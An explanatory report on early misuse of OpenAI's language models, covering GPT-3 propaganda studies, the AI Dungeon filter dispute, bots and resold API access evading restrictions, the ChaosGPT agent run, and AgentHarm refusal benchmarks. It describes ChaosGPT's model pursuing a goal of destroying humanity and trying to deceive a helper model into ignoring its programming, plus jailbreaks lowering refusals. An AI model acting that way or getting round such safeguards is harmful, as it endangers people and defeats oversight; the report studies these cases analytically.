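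The persuasion survey came closest to measuring harm. CSET showed people short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected. The messages were about withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. After people saw five messages against sanctions, the percentage who opposed sanctions doubled. Breaking Defense reported a smaller effect from the same research, saying that readers of the arguments were 50% more likely to oppose sanctions than a control group. Both figures are relative, so they don't show how many more people opposed sanctions. A 50% rise could be from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 60%.

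Micah Musser, another of the researchers, said they did not know how long the effect lasted. People had also chosen the best of GPT-3's messages for the survey, so the results reflected their choices as well as the model's writing. A human propagandist might have written five equally good tweets in half an hour, in which case GPT-3's advantage would have been in writing the next five hundred.

CSET regarded its results as a low-end estimate, because a government with more money and fewer scruples could do more. Even so, it described a future flood of automated propaganda as plausible but not inevitable. Because GPT-3's text was so hard to distinguish from human writing, CSET advised defenders to target the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to identify who or what had written it.

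### Whether readers could tell the difference

OpenAI had already tested whether people could recognise GPT-3's text as machine-written. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper introducing GPT-3, describes an experiment in which members of the American public read news articles of about 200 words and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. Their accuracy was 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, 76% on those from the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% on those from the largest, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Only 12% of judgements were correct on the most convincing article, which described a split in the United Methodist Church.

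People might do better with more text, so OpenAI ran a second test with articles of about 500 words. It took 12 Reuters stories, had GPT-3 write its own version of each, and showed the articles to around 80 people. They again scored 52%, compared with 88% on the bad model's articles.

This seems to conflict with Buchanan's remark about length because the two tests had different standards. In OpenAI's test, GPT-3 only had to sound like a news agency, while Buchanan wanted coherent, persuasive articles.

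Readers can be fooled about a text's origin without changing their views, as the Cornell surveys on GPT-2 had shown. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) asked people whether articles were credible, and also tested whether stories about immigration changed their attitudes. Some people read an original from the Huffington Post, Fox News or the Associated Press, and others read a GPT-2 version, with or without a notice that AI had written it. None of the stories changed people's attitudes to immigration. Kreps and colleagues concluded that text could sound credible without persuading readers, at least on the topics they had studied.

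The results probably differ from those of CSET's survey in large part because of the subject. Most Americans have heard arguments about immigration for years and have made up their minds, while far fewer have a firm opinion on sanctions against China. Another possible reason is that GPT-3 produced better writing than GPT-2. If the subject is the main reason, propaganda from language models would work best on questions people have hardly thought about, which rarely decide elections.

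### From plausible text to changed opinions

To do harm on a large scale, a propagandist has to choose to use a model, get its text in front of people and convince them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call the last two steps "receive" and "accept", and compare the cost of both with ordinary political campaigning. Even a persuasive text has little overall effect if few people see it. If an article moves its readers by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but only one person in a thousand sees it, the average shift across the country is 0.003 points. In the early experiments, researchers gave the text to every participant, so they measured only acceptance.

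Later experiments found that AI-written text had modest effects on readers' views. Stanford Department of Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes studies in which AI-written messages on subjects such as a smoking ban and a carbon tax typically moved people by 2 to 4 points out of 100, about as much as messages by ordinary people did. Stanford HAI's *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024) covers a more direct test of GPT-3. Researchers took six articles from real covert foreign campaigns, had GPT-3 write articles on the same topics, and found these nearly as persuasive as the originals. AI's advantage over human writers was that it could produce more text at lower cost, as Brundage and colleagues had expected in 2018.

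For some time it was unclear whether propagandists would use that advantage. Musser said after the CSET study that it would not surprise him if they had started using language models, but "the best we can do at this point is guess". In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, by researchers from OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford, still described the threat as emerging (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023).

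That December, BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed a website called DCWeekly as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 23,000 of the site's articles, from before and after its operators adopted AI tools, to test what AI had changed. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site doubled its output and its articles remained as persuasive as before. This is good evidence that a real campaign gained from AI, though its readership may not have grown as much as its output.

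*Propaganda Forensics* (2026) adds evidence of AI writing in pro-Russian propaganda, including prompts that the operators had apparently left in the articles by mistake. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) describes how Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated images and video during the conflict with the United States and Israel. Those images and videos are closer to the deepfakes people feared in 2018 than to GPT-3's tweets.

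The reach and effect of propaganda are harder to study, since researchers can hardly run a secret campaign on the public. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates a social network in which software agents play both the campaigners and their audience. The simulation can track a message from its author to the simulated people who see it, but its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion", according to the paper.

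The available evidence suggests that AI manipulation has had little reach. Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that it was widespread or that it worked better than human-written material. AI providers investigated influence operations that used their models and found little sign that many people had shared the content. About 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading is classified as AI-generated. That figure may be too low, because AI-generated text that passes for human writing could easily be missed.

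## What did people do with the first products built on the API?

In the first two years of its API, OpenAI found a wider range of misuse than the propaganda that researchers had feared. People wrote spam for dubious medical products, acted out racist fantasies and, in a game called AI Dungeon, produced sexual stories involving children. OpenAI and the developers who depended on it often had to act fast, knowing little about who had written a text or why, and some of their measures affected people who had done nothing wrong.

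### OpenAI's account of March 2022

In March 2022 OpenAI reported that it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for much more than influence operations. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse and had expected other kinds to be rare. Its two examples were medical spam and racist role-play.

OpenAI had prepared for different kinds of misuse, first designing its rules and detection systems to catch misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. For example, rules against propaganda are little help with racist role-play, because a person who acts out such a fantasy with a model deceives nobody and may never share the text.

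OpenAI said it was looking for ways to share statistics on these incidents later that year, but the only figure it gave was "hundreds". It didn't break this down by type of misuse or say how many offenders were developers with their own API keys rather than end users of someone else's product. Hundreds of offenders would be a lot relative to the 300 or so applications live in early 2021, but very few among all their users.

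The figure also covers only the people OpenAI caught. A propagandist who asks for one plausible tweet at a time is harder to notice than a spammer who produces the same advertisement a thousand times. So OpenAI's account is good evidence that spam and abusive role-play were more common than it had expected, but weaker evidence that propaganda was rare.

### AI Dungeon before the filter

The best documented case from this period is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by Latitude, a Utah company with about 20 employees. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton told Utah Business that a player might hand a dragon a pastry and end up opening a bakery with the dragon. The game came out in December 2019, ran on GPT-2, and attracted 100,000 players in its first week.

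In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3 to its game AI Dungeon through OpenAI's API. OpenAI featured the game in its marketing, although few products could have been more open-ended. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude.

Latitude tried to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API, as Walton explained that August, posting as nickwalton00 (2020). He also mentioned two details that became important later. Latitude had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a collection of text adventures, and the game sent the model only about the last thousand tokens of the story with each request.

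Problems had appeared long before. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged that several players had sent him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. In the game's early months, players also noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and they warned others online. Latitude added an optional safe mode that filtered out suggestions containing certain words, and banned players when it learned they had produced sexual content featuring children.

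However, it did not look for such content systematically. In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business that Latitude wanted to help players avoid material they disliked rather than restrict what they wrote. Many players wanted sexual stories about adults, and Latitude allowed those.

### The filter of April 2021

In April 2021 OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories involving children. It asked Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman told Wired that some decisions about content were difficult but that this one was not.

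AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to its players, describes the choice Latitude faced. The company could build its own filters in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude believed there was a real risk that OpenAI would shut it down, and it decided to build its own filters.

The filter went live on 26 April as an unannounced test. Players whose stories triggered it saw a message that the AI didn't know what to say, and speculated about the reason until Latitude published an explanation the next day.

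The filter made obvious mistakes. It flagged an "8-year-old laptop", presumably because it detected the age but not what the age referred to. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word. In another of the player's stories, the filter prevented a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Players also posted examples of text that the filter should have caught but didn't.

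The first version of the filter automatically banned accounts as well as blocking text, which made these mistakes more serious. Latitude later admitted that it had wrongly banned some players.

Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. They stopped reading if a flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, they might go through the player's other stories for further violations. Walton said people looked at stories only in "very few cases", but players had thought of the game as private, and Latitude had not warned them.

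Around the same time, a player interested in computer security revealed a flaw that had let outsiders access every story in the game. The player had downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April and analysed 188,000 of them. About 31% contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit.

That percentage shows how popular sexual content was but doesn't measure misuse, because it comes from a search for words and Latitude permitted explicit stories about consenting adults. Nobody has published a figure for the stories OpenAI objected to, and Latitude declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained any sexual content.

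### What the model wrote by itself

Latitude eventually concluded that many of the players it had flagged or banned were not at fault. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the text adventures Latitude had used for fine-tuning, which it had not screened properly. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but later found that OpenAI's base model had also been trained on unsafe data, so the game kept producing forbidden content that players had not asked for.

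OpenAI has not confirmed this finding in detail, but its 2022 account makes it plausible. OpenAI wrote that it at first saw GPT-3 as an internal research project rather than a product, and that it filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have.

It was hard to separate the player's words from the model's because each request included the recent part of the story, most of which the model had written. If the model introduced a forbidden scene and the player typed "I leave the room", the next request would contain both the scene and the player's attempt to get away from it, and a filter that read the whole request would flag it. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* described automatic bans that worked much like this. The comment is weak evidence for the exact mechanism, but Latitude confirmed that some players had lost their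 accounts over content they didn't write.

In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories and reached a new agreement with OpenAI. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would continue the story instead of GPT-3. Players got slower responses, but the filter no longer interrupted their games. Latitude's own rules now determined what the game allowed. They were narrower than OpenAI's filter but still included a ban on sexual content involving children.

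Latitude later also changed what it filtered. According to a guide from AI Dungeon, the game now generates several responses to each input and shows the player one that passes the filter. If none passes, the player gets an explanation and some ways to continue. Latitude moderates only the stories that players publish. Filtering responses suits a game in which either the player or the model may have introduced the forbidden content, because no one has to decide which of them did.

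### Where OpenAI and Latitude disagree

The two companies give different accounts of who discovered the problem. OpenAI credited its monitoring system. Latitude says that it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. Both may have noticed independently, since OpenAI was watching API traffic and Latitude could see what players shared publicly.

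The accounts also differ on whether the rule was new. Latitude says that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit this material, and that Latitude agreed with the change. Utah Business, which covered the dispute three weeks after the filter appeared, reported that the content already violated OpenAI's terms of service. Latitude had been banning players who sought out such stories before OpenAI intervened, so the difference matters little for them. It matters more for judging whether the deadline was fair, because a company that has ignored an existing rule has less reason to complain about short notice than one that has just received a new rule.

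An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, whereas Latitude remembers having a choice. The accounts probably differ because Latitude made its choice before 26 April, while the spokesperson was speaking after Latitude's own filter had gone wrong. The August agreement, which relied on OpenAI's filter, is consistent with this.

The most serious disagreement is about who produced the content. OpenAI's 2021 statements focused on what players typed, while Latitude put much of the blame on training data in its apology. Steven Adler, who then led OpenAI's product safety team, partly supports Latitude. In an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he recalls that users sometimes initiated the sexual fantasies and the AI sometimes did. Adler had left OpenAI and was criticising it when he wrote this, but he had also been responsible for dealing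 with the problem.

Latitude also changed its explanation of why staff read stories. In 2021 Walton said they did so to check the filter's accuracy and remove content that broke Latitude's terms. In its later apology, Latitude said it had to do this to remain compliant with OpenAI. Both explanations may be true, but Latitude had reasons to emphasise each when it did. In 2021 OpenAI was its only supplier of language models. By the time of the apology, Latitude had moved to other providers and was trying to win back its players.

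### Access through other people's products

OpenAI knew the game AI Dungeon well and had promoted it. In other cases, people used GPT-3 through products that their developers no longer controlled or didn't want OpenAI to control.

In late September and early October 2020, a GPT-3 bot using the account thegentlemetre posted hundreds of comments on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million members. It wrote several paragraphs at a time, sometimes within a minute of a question appearing. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that many of the comments were harmless, such as a story about people living in lift shafts, but others promoted conspiracy theories. When someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot claimed that its parents, teachers and friends had kept it alive. Readers replied sincerely, and the comment received 157 upvotes.

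Philip Winston, a writer, became suspicious of the speed and style of the comments and asked about them on a forum for GPT-3 users. Other members recognised the style of Philosopher AI, an app that the developer Murat Ayfer had built on the API. The comments tended to be six paragraphs long, which was the app's limit, and one contained the label "Phil. AI". Ayfer told Gizmodo that someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone version of the app to avoid its captcha, a test meant to keep out automated programs. He fixed the problem, and the long comments stopped.

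Neither report contains any sign that OpenAI detected the bot or acted against it. The bot's requests used Ayfer's key, and a single question about the meaning of life would have looked much like any other sent through a philosophy app. The bot was unusual in how fast it commented and where its comments appeared, which Reddit's users could see but OpenAI couldn't. OpenAI had introduced production review only weeks before, but a review of the app's design might not have revealed that its captcha was easy to bypass.

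OpenAI did intervene with Project December, a website where people could talk to chatbots or design their own. Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, had opened it to the public in 2020 using a credential borrowed from a tester, while OpenAI was vetting testers individually. The main chatbot, Samantha, was meant to be warm and curious. The site got little attention until July 2021, when the San Francisco Chronicle wrote about a man who had used it to imitate his fiancée, who had died in 2012.

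Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity to handle the new visitors. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), OpenAI replied that it was concerned people might train racist or overtly sexual chatbots, and it set conditions that included an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused, arguing that a conversation with a chatbot is the most private kind because no other person takes part. In early September OpenAI told him it was ending his access. Samantha ran on weaker models for a while before Rohrer shut it down.

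The reports on Project December do not mention anyone being harmed. OpenAI acted because of what people might do with the site, and the man who had talked to an imitation of his fiancée had not hurt anyone. A columnist for The Next Web (2021) thought OpenAI was right not to support a "snake oil project". Rohrer considered the idea that chatbots could be dangerous "laughable" and believed adults should be free to talk to whatever they liked.

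Rohrer's confidence looks misplaced now. Adler's essay describes several people who killed themselves after intense conversations with later chatbots, although these cases do not show that Samantha was dangerous. One of these people died after OpenAI shut down a ChatGPT persona he loved, so shutting down a chatbot can also carry risks.

By early 2023 some developers were advertising the lack of restrictions as a feature. The security company Check Point found people on criminal forums selling access to chatbots on the messaging service Telegram that passed customers' requests to OpenAI's API. Check Point's *Cybercriminals Bypass ChatGPT Restrictions to Generate Malicious Content* (2023) includes a phishing email and malicious code produced this way. One seller offered 20 free queries and then charged $5.50 for every 100. At one query per review, the hotelier from earlier could have bought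 two hundred fake reviews for $11, far more than OpenAI would have charged. Customers were presumably paying for convenience and to avoid opening an account in their own name.

The sellers did not have to defeat any of ChatGPT's restrictions, although news stories described what they did as getting around them. ChatGPT refused requests for phishing emails, while the API gave access to another model, text-davinci-003, as Rappler's *Cybercriminals bypass OpenAI ChatGPT restrictions* notes, citing Ars Technica. Check Point thought the API had "very few if any anti-abuse measures". OpenAI's policies applied to the API, and OpenAI monitored its use. But it left much of the prevention to application developers, which fails when the developer's business is selling access to people who want to break the rules.

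The scale of this trade is unknown. Check Point reported advertisements and sample outputs but no victims or sales figures, and OpenAI did not immediately respond when Ars Technica asked whether it knew of the findings. Three months earlier, OpenAI had stopped requiring developers to register their applications. That change probably made little difference, because someone selling a phishing tool would have been unlikely to submit it for review.

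### Text without context

In all these cases OpenAI could see some of the text but knew little about the situation in which people used it. In AI Dungeon, a player's reason for writing a story sometimes mattered a great deal. One player told Vice that the game had helped them deal with memories of childhood sexual abuse because they could pause or change a scene at any moment. A classifier might not distinguish stories like this from those OpenAI wanted to stop. It is reasonable to think a company should block such text whoever writes it, but banning a player accuses them of something and reading their other stories treats them as a suspect, and both require more certainty than a list of flagged words can provide.

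Getting more context usually means that someone has to read more of what people write, and this also exposed AI Dungeon's players to a leak. OpenAI had contractors label text to help it identify sexual content involving children. One of them posted parts of players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and claimed to have information that could identify a player. In its notice about the leak, Latitude said that the data had been shared without its knowledge or permission, and that OpenAI had stopped sending samples to the contractor's firm. Latitude also admitted that it should have told players sooner.

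The dispute hurt Latitude. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks, players cancelled subscriptions, and some looked for alternatives. NovelAI, a new competitor, gained more than 6,000 members on its chat server in a few days, before it had a working product. It planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-weight model, so that OpenAI could not control its content.

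OpenAI had good reason to demand quick action against sexual content involving children, and a crude filter was better than allowing that content for months. The automatic bans are harder to defend, because Latitude could have blocked the text at once and waited to ban anyone until it knew how often the filter was wrong. Latitude had 20 people, and it tried to separate forbidden from permitted sexual content in a very short time, under threat of losing its only supplier.

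OpenAI avoided the problem by banning all sexual content meant to arouse. Adler says it did so after months of debate, mainly because it was concerned about users' intense emotional attachments to chatbots, but also because it lacked the tools to manage such use safely. The ban made enforcement simpler, but it also applied to adults whose stories had not been part of the problem.

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The plan requires OpenAI to know users' ages, which are difficult to infer from conversations, and its age-detection system made too many errors. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the feature. They expected it to encourage emotional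 dependence and thought that minors would gain access to it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had postponed the launch indefinitely. According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the feature still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

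## What happened when users told models to pursue destructive goals?

In the best-known case, very little happened. In April 2023 an anonymous user ran a program called ChaosGPT, which connected an OpenAI model to the web and told it to destroy humanity. The model looked up nuclear weapons, failed to recruit a second model and posted a few tweets. It wasn't capable of much more. Newer models are far more capable, and developers have trained them to refuse more harmful tasks, although they still carry out some.

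### How Auto-GPT worked

ChaosGPT was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a free program that turned OpenAI's models into agents. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, traces Auto-GPT to Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh who put it online on 30 March 2023. OpenAI only supplied the models behind Auto-GPT, though Fox News described it as OpenAI's own product. Richards had business uses in mind. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the standard instructions for an agent named Entrepreneur-GPT, whose goals were to increase its net worth, grow a Twitter account and run several businesses.

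A language model can only produce text, so it can't run a web search or save a file by itself. Auto-GPT did these things on the model's instructions, in a loop:

1. Auto-GPT sent the model a prompt with its role, its goals, a list of about 20 commands and a summary of what had happened so far.
2. The model replied in a fixed format with its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and one command.
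3. Auto-GPT carried out the command.
4. Auto-GPT stored the model's reply and the result.
5. Auto-GPT put the relevant parts of this record into a new prompt, and the loop started again.

The commands included searching Google, reading a web page, writing to a file, running code and starting another model as a helper. Some versions could also post tweets. The model could also do nothing or mark its task complete.

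Auto-GPT needed the record because the model could process only a few thousand words at a time and retained nothing between requests. According to *Decoding Auto-GPT*, the program turned each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. Auto-GPT could then compare embeddings to find the earlier steps most related to the current one.

*Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's forum, works through Auto-GPT's loop by hand with a harmless goal. A developer gave GPT-4 Auto-GPT's instructions and asked for a short story about flowers. The model's first command was a Google search for types of flowers and their meanings. It then planned to pick an idea, write the story, save it to a file, make a cover image and tweet everything to the user. ChaosGPT pursued its goal of destroying humanity in much the same way.

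Auto-GPT normally waited for the user to approve each command, but in "continuous mode" it carried on without asking. Richards's company, Significant Gravitas, advised against this mode in its *Auto-GPT* documentation because the agent might run forever or do things the user would not have authorised. The project, now spelled AutoGPT, kept the warning in its later user guide. Approving each command protects users from an agent's mistakes, but it does little to stop a user who wants the harmful result, because that user can approve every command.

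### The run in April 2023

The user posted a video of the experiment on YouTube on 5 April, six days after Richards released Auto-GPT. It lasts about 25 minutes. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user had given the model the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". It had five goals:

- Destroy humanity
- Take over the world
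- Spread chaos and destruction
- Control people by manipulating them
- Become immortal

Each goal came with a short explanation. The third goal, for example, was for the AI's own amusement. The user chose continuous mode and, according to Greek Reporter, typed "y" when the program asked for confirmation.

In its first reply, which Futurism quotes, the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans so that it could plan how to use them. It proposed to search Google, write an article about the results and include the weapons in its long-term planning. In the space for criticism, it wrote that it would need help from other GPT models.

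The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, the most powerful nuclear bomb ever detonated, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. ChaosGPT saved notes on what it found. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) recounts that the model then proposed tweeting about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. The tweet asked what would happen if ChaosGPT got its hands on one.

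Later ChaosGPT started a helper that ran on GPT-3.5 and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper declined, replying that it was focused only on peace. The main model produced a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. The helper declined again, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google on its own.

The main model also reasoned that it needed more power before it could get such a weapon, and that it could gain power by manipulating people on Twitter. The Decoder found it odd that the model planned to do this legally. This was probably because Auto-GPT's standard prompt included an instruction for every agent to pursue "simple strategies with no legal complications". The user had apparently replaced the business goals with destructive ones and left that line in.

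A second tweet on 5 April called humans some of the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence and promised to help eliminate them. When Vice reported on the experiment, ChaosGPT had achieved nothing beyond these two tweets, and the account had 19 followers. Press coverage brought it a larger audience. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, one tweet had more than 160 likes after a week, the other had more than 400, and the video had 119,000 views. The account later tweeted that the masses were easily swayed, and on 9 April it tried to recruit some internet personalities. None of the reports mentions a physical effect or a person who acted on the tweets.

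Posting a tweet was the only command on Auto-GPT's list that was sure to put text in front of other people, so a model with almost any goal was likely to use it sooner or later. GPT-4 also planned to tweet its story about flowers. Tweeting therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model had concluded propaganda was the best route to world domination.

### Which model it was, and whether it bypassed a filter

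All the detailed accounts agree that the helper ran on GPT-3.5, but it is less clear which one was the main model. The Decoder reported that ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, while other outlets linked it to GPT-4, mostly because Richards had built Auto-GPT to show off that model. Auto-GPT used GPT-4 by default but had a GPT-3.5-only option for people without GPT-4 access, and GPT-4's API still had a waitlist at the time. The evidence slightly favors GPT-3.5, but The Decoder may have confused the main model with the helper. According to Know Your Meme, the video's description mentions only "the official OpenAI API".

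That description shows that ChaosGPT used the raw API rather than ChatGPT or another company's application. Auto-GPT required a paid OpenAI account, so OpenAI had billing details for the owner of the API key.

The sources disagree more seriously about safeguards. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, write that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters" and turned the model into an agent. The news reports describe no bypass. In their accounts, the user gave the program a character and some goals, and the model started work. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation whose *AI Safety Newsletter #2* (April 2023) also describes only an instruction to destroy humanity.

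Hendrycks and colleagues may have meant that the model pursued goals inside Auto-GPT that it would have refused in a chat. This would be a bypass in a loose sense, but nobody seems to have checked whether the same model refused those goals in a chat. The user's changes to Auto-GPT could also have included something the reports missed. But the only known attempt to get around a safeguard was the main model's message telling the helper to ignore its programming, and it failed.

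A user who defeats one of OpenAI's filters has shown that it can fail against someone determined. But if a user simply types "destroy humanity" and the model starts planning, there was no working filter against that request.

### OpenAI's silence

The reports by Vice, Futurism, The Decoder and Fox News contain no comment from OpenAI, which supplied the model. If the company closed the user's account, it does not appear to have announced it. In *ChaosGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one commenter wanted the program shut down immediately in case it ran code to hack into a country's nuclear weapons. Another replied that important systems have passwords, and that an AI was no better than an ordinary hacker at getting past them. A third said that Twitter had banned ChaosGPT's account.

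OpenAI was in a good position to notice the instruction to destroy humanity. Auto-GPT normally included the agent's goals in every prompt, so OpenAI would have received the instruction at each step, along with the model's plans for carrying it out. In most of the earlier cases, such as AI Dungeon, OpenAI saw pieces of text without knowing what they were for. But a company that bans everyone who sends such words will also ban novelists and safety researchers. OpenAI may have judged the requests harmless, or it may never have looked at them.

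The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* describes OpenAI's response to another widely shared video. An engineer known as STS 3D had used OpenAI's Realtime API to build a rifle that aimed and fired in response to spoken commands, and OpenAI quickly cut off the engineer's access. Unlike ChaosGPT, the rifle could have hurt someone, and OpenAI had a clear policy against using its models in weapons systems. The comparison suggests that OpenAI cared more about what a system could do than about how alarming its stated purpose was.

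OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT at any time by disabling its API key. A commenter on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post about AI agents on the forum LessWrong, considered this an important protection, because even an agent that hacked into other computers would still need OpenAI's servers to run the model. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can't be stopped this way. In 2023, the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that most agents like ChaosGPT relied on OpenAI's API, but that free models might one day be good enough to replace it.

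### Why one model went along and another declined

Reconstructions of Auto-GPT's prompt show that the main model and the helper received very different text. The table shows what each received.

| | Main model | Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Role | A destructive, power-hungry AI | A name and a short task, which the main model wrote |
| Goals | All five, in every prompt | None, unless the main model passed them on |
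| Form of answer | Thoughts, a plan and one command, in a fixed format | Ordinary text |
| Response | Went along | Declined twice |

These differences suggest several explanations, but no one has tested them on ChaosGPT itself. The main model was given a villain's role, and the text used to train language models contains many villains. A user on OpenAI's forum thought this was why ChaosGPT made the classic mistakes of film and cartoon villains. The helper had no such role, so it may have answered as an ordinary assistant would.

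The fixed format may also have mattered. At each step, the main model had to choose its next command from a list, but it never had to decide whether to destroy humanity. Searching for famous weapons and saving notes are harmless in themselves. The helper, by contrast, received a direct request about deadly weapons, which refusal training covers more obviously.

Auto-GPT also put the role and goals in the system prompt, which normally carries a developer's instructions, and models may give those priority over a user's. If the main model was GPT-4, the difference could come partly from the models themselves. Chance may also have contributed, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.

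An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by sending the same request to one model many times, with and without the role, the goals and the fixed format. A single video isn't enough to do this, but it shows that the helper's refusal offered little protection, because the main model could do the same research with a Google search.

### A stunt, a proof or a warning?

Many people thought ChaosGPT was a joke. On OpenAI's forum, users called it clickbait and compared it to Professor Chaos, a comically incompetent villain from the cartoon *South Park*. The evidence mostly supports them. The person who ran ChaosGPT gave it a silly name, filmed it and let it post its plans on Twitter, where the only account it followed was OpenAI's. Someone who seriously wanted to kill people would have had strong reasons to keep quiet. Nobody has identified the person, so we still can't be sure what they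 wanted.

One LessWrong commenter who suspected that ChaosGPT was a joke still wanted its user prosecuted, and argued that people should regard such experiments as extremely unethical, perhaps even as attempted terrorism. Another replied that existing law probably covers the dangerous cases. A person who rolls a boulder down a hill can face charges even if it hits nobody, and the same principle applies to software. By that reasoning, the ChaosGPT user committed no crime, because the program had no realistic chance of hurting anyone. Doing the same thing with a much more capable model could be reckless, even if the user meant it as a joke.

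The Center for AI Safety's newsletter argues that if someone builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person has to ask it to do so. It calls this an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which any member of a group can act alone, so the outcome depends on the member most willing to act. The danger grows with the number of users. ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users in early 2023, so if one in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be ten such users.

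ChaosGPT is good evidence that someone will tell a model to pursue destructive goals soon after it becomes possible to do so. It is weaker evidence that someone will do this when the model might succeed, because a person who finds it funny to watch a chatbot search for bombs may not want a bomb to go off.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a much better example in the same paper: Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the end of the world. In 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult shows that a few people really do have the goal that ChaosGPT's user apparently typed in for fun. The paper also points out that psychopaths and sociopaths make up around 3% of the population, but this is less convincing evidence because very few of them ever try to commit mass murder.

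Hendrycks and colleagues also saw ChaosGPT as a warning about later systems. They thought it was harmless only because it couldn't make good long-term plans, hack into computers, or survive and spread. People who used similar programs in 2023 also found them limited. One LessWrong commenter spent several days using Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, a similar agent, and found they lost track even when writing blog posts from a list.

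Some of the problems came from Auto-GPT rather than the models. The developer who analyzed its prompt found that Auto-GPT put each of the model's replies into the next prompt twice. It also didn't pass on the results of earlier steps when the main model started a helper. ChaosGPT spent part of its run arguing with a helper, but the developer thought helpers were unnecessary because the main model could have made the same decisions itself.

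People drew different conclusions from this poor performance. A sceptic on LessWrong called ChaosGPT's planning "laughably bad" and took it as some evidence that connecting language models in this way would not lead to powerful AI. They conceded, though, that if a model could plan at all, later ones might plan far better, perhaps within five years. Another commenter was worried because such a crude program worked even a little. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, told Kahn that the most immediate danger was users accidentally running up large bills with OpenAI.

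Break-ins by models in 2026 showed that those who saw a warning were more right about what models could do. That doesn't settle whether a capable model would go along with a destructive goal, which researchers have since tried to measure.

### How often models refuse harmful tasks

In October 2024, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published *AgentHarm*, a benchmark (a standard test) with 110 harmful tasks for agents. The tasks fall into 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In one task, the user asks the agent to find someone on the dark web who can make a fake passport. The agent's tools are simulated, so its actions don't affect the real world. The benchmark measures how often a model refuses and, when it doesn't refuse, how much of the task it completes.

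Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o about half, and Mistral Large 2, from a French company, about 1%. The researchers then added a jailbreak, text designed to get round refusal training. GPT-4o's refusals fell to about 14%, and it kept most of its ability to carry out the tasks.

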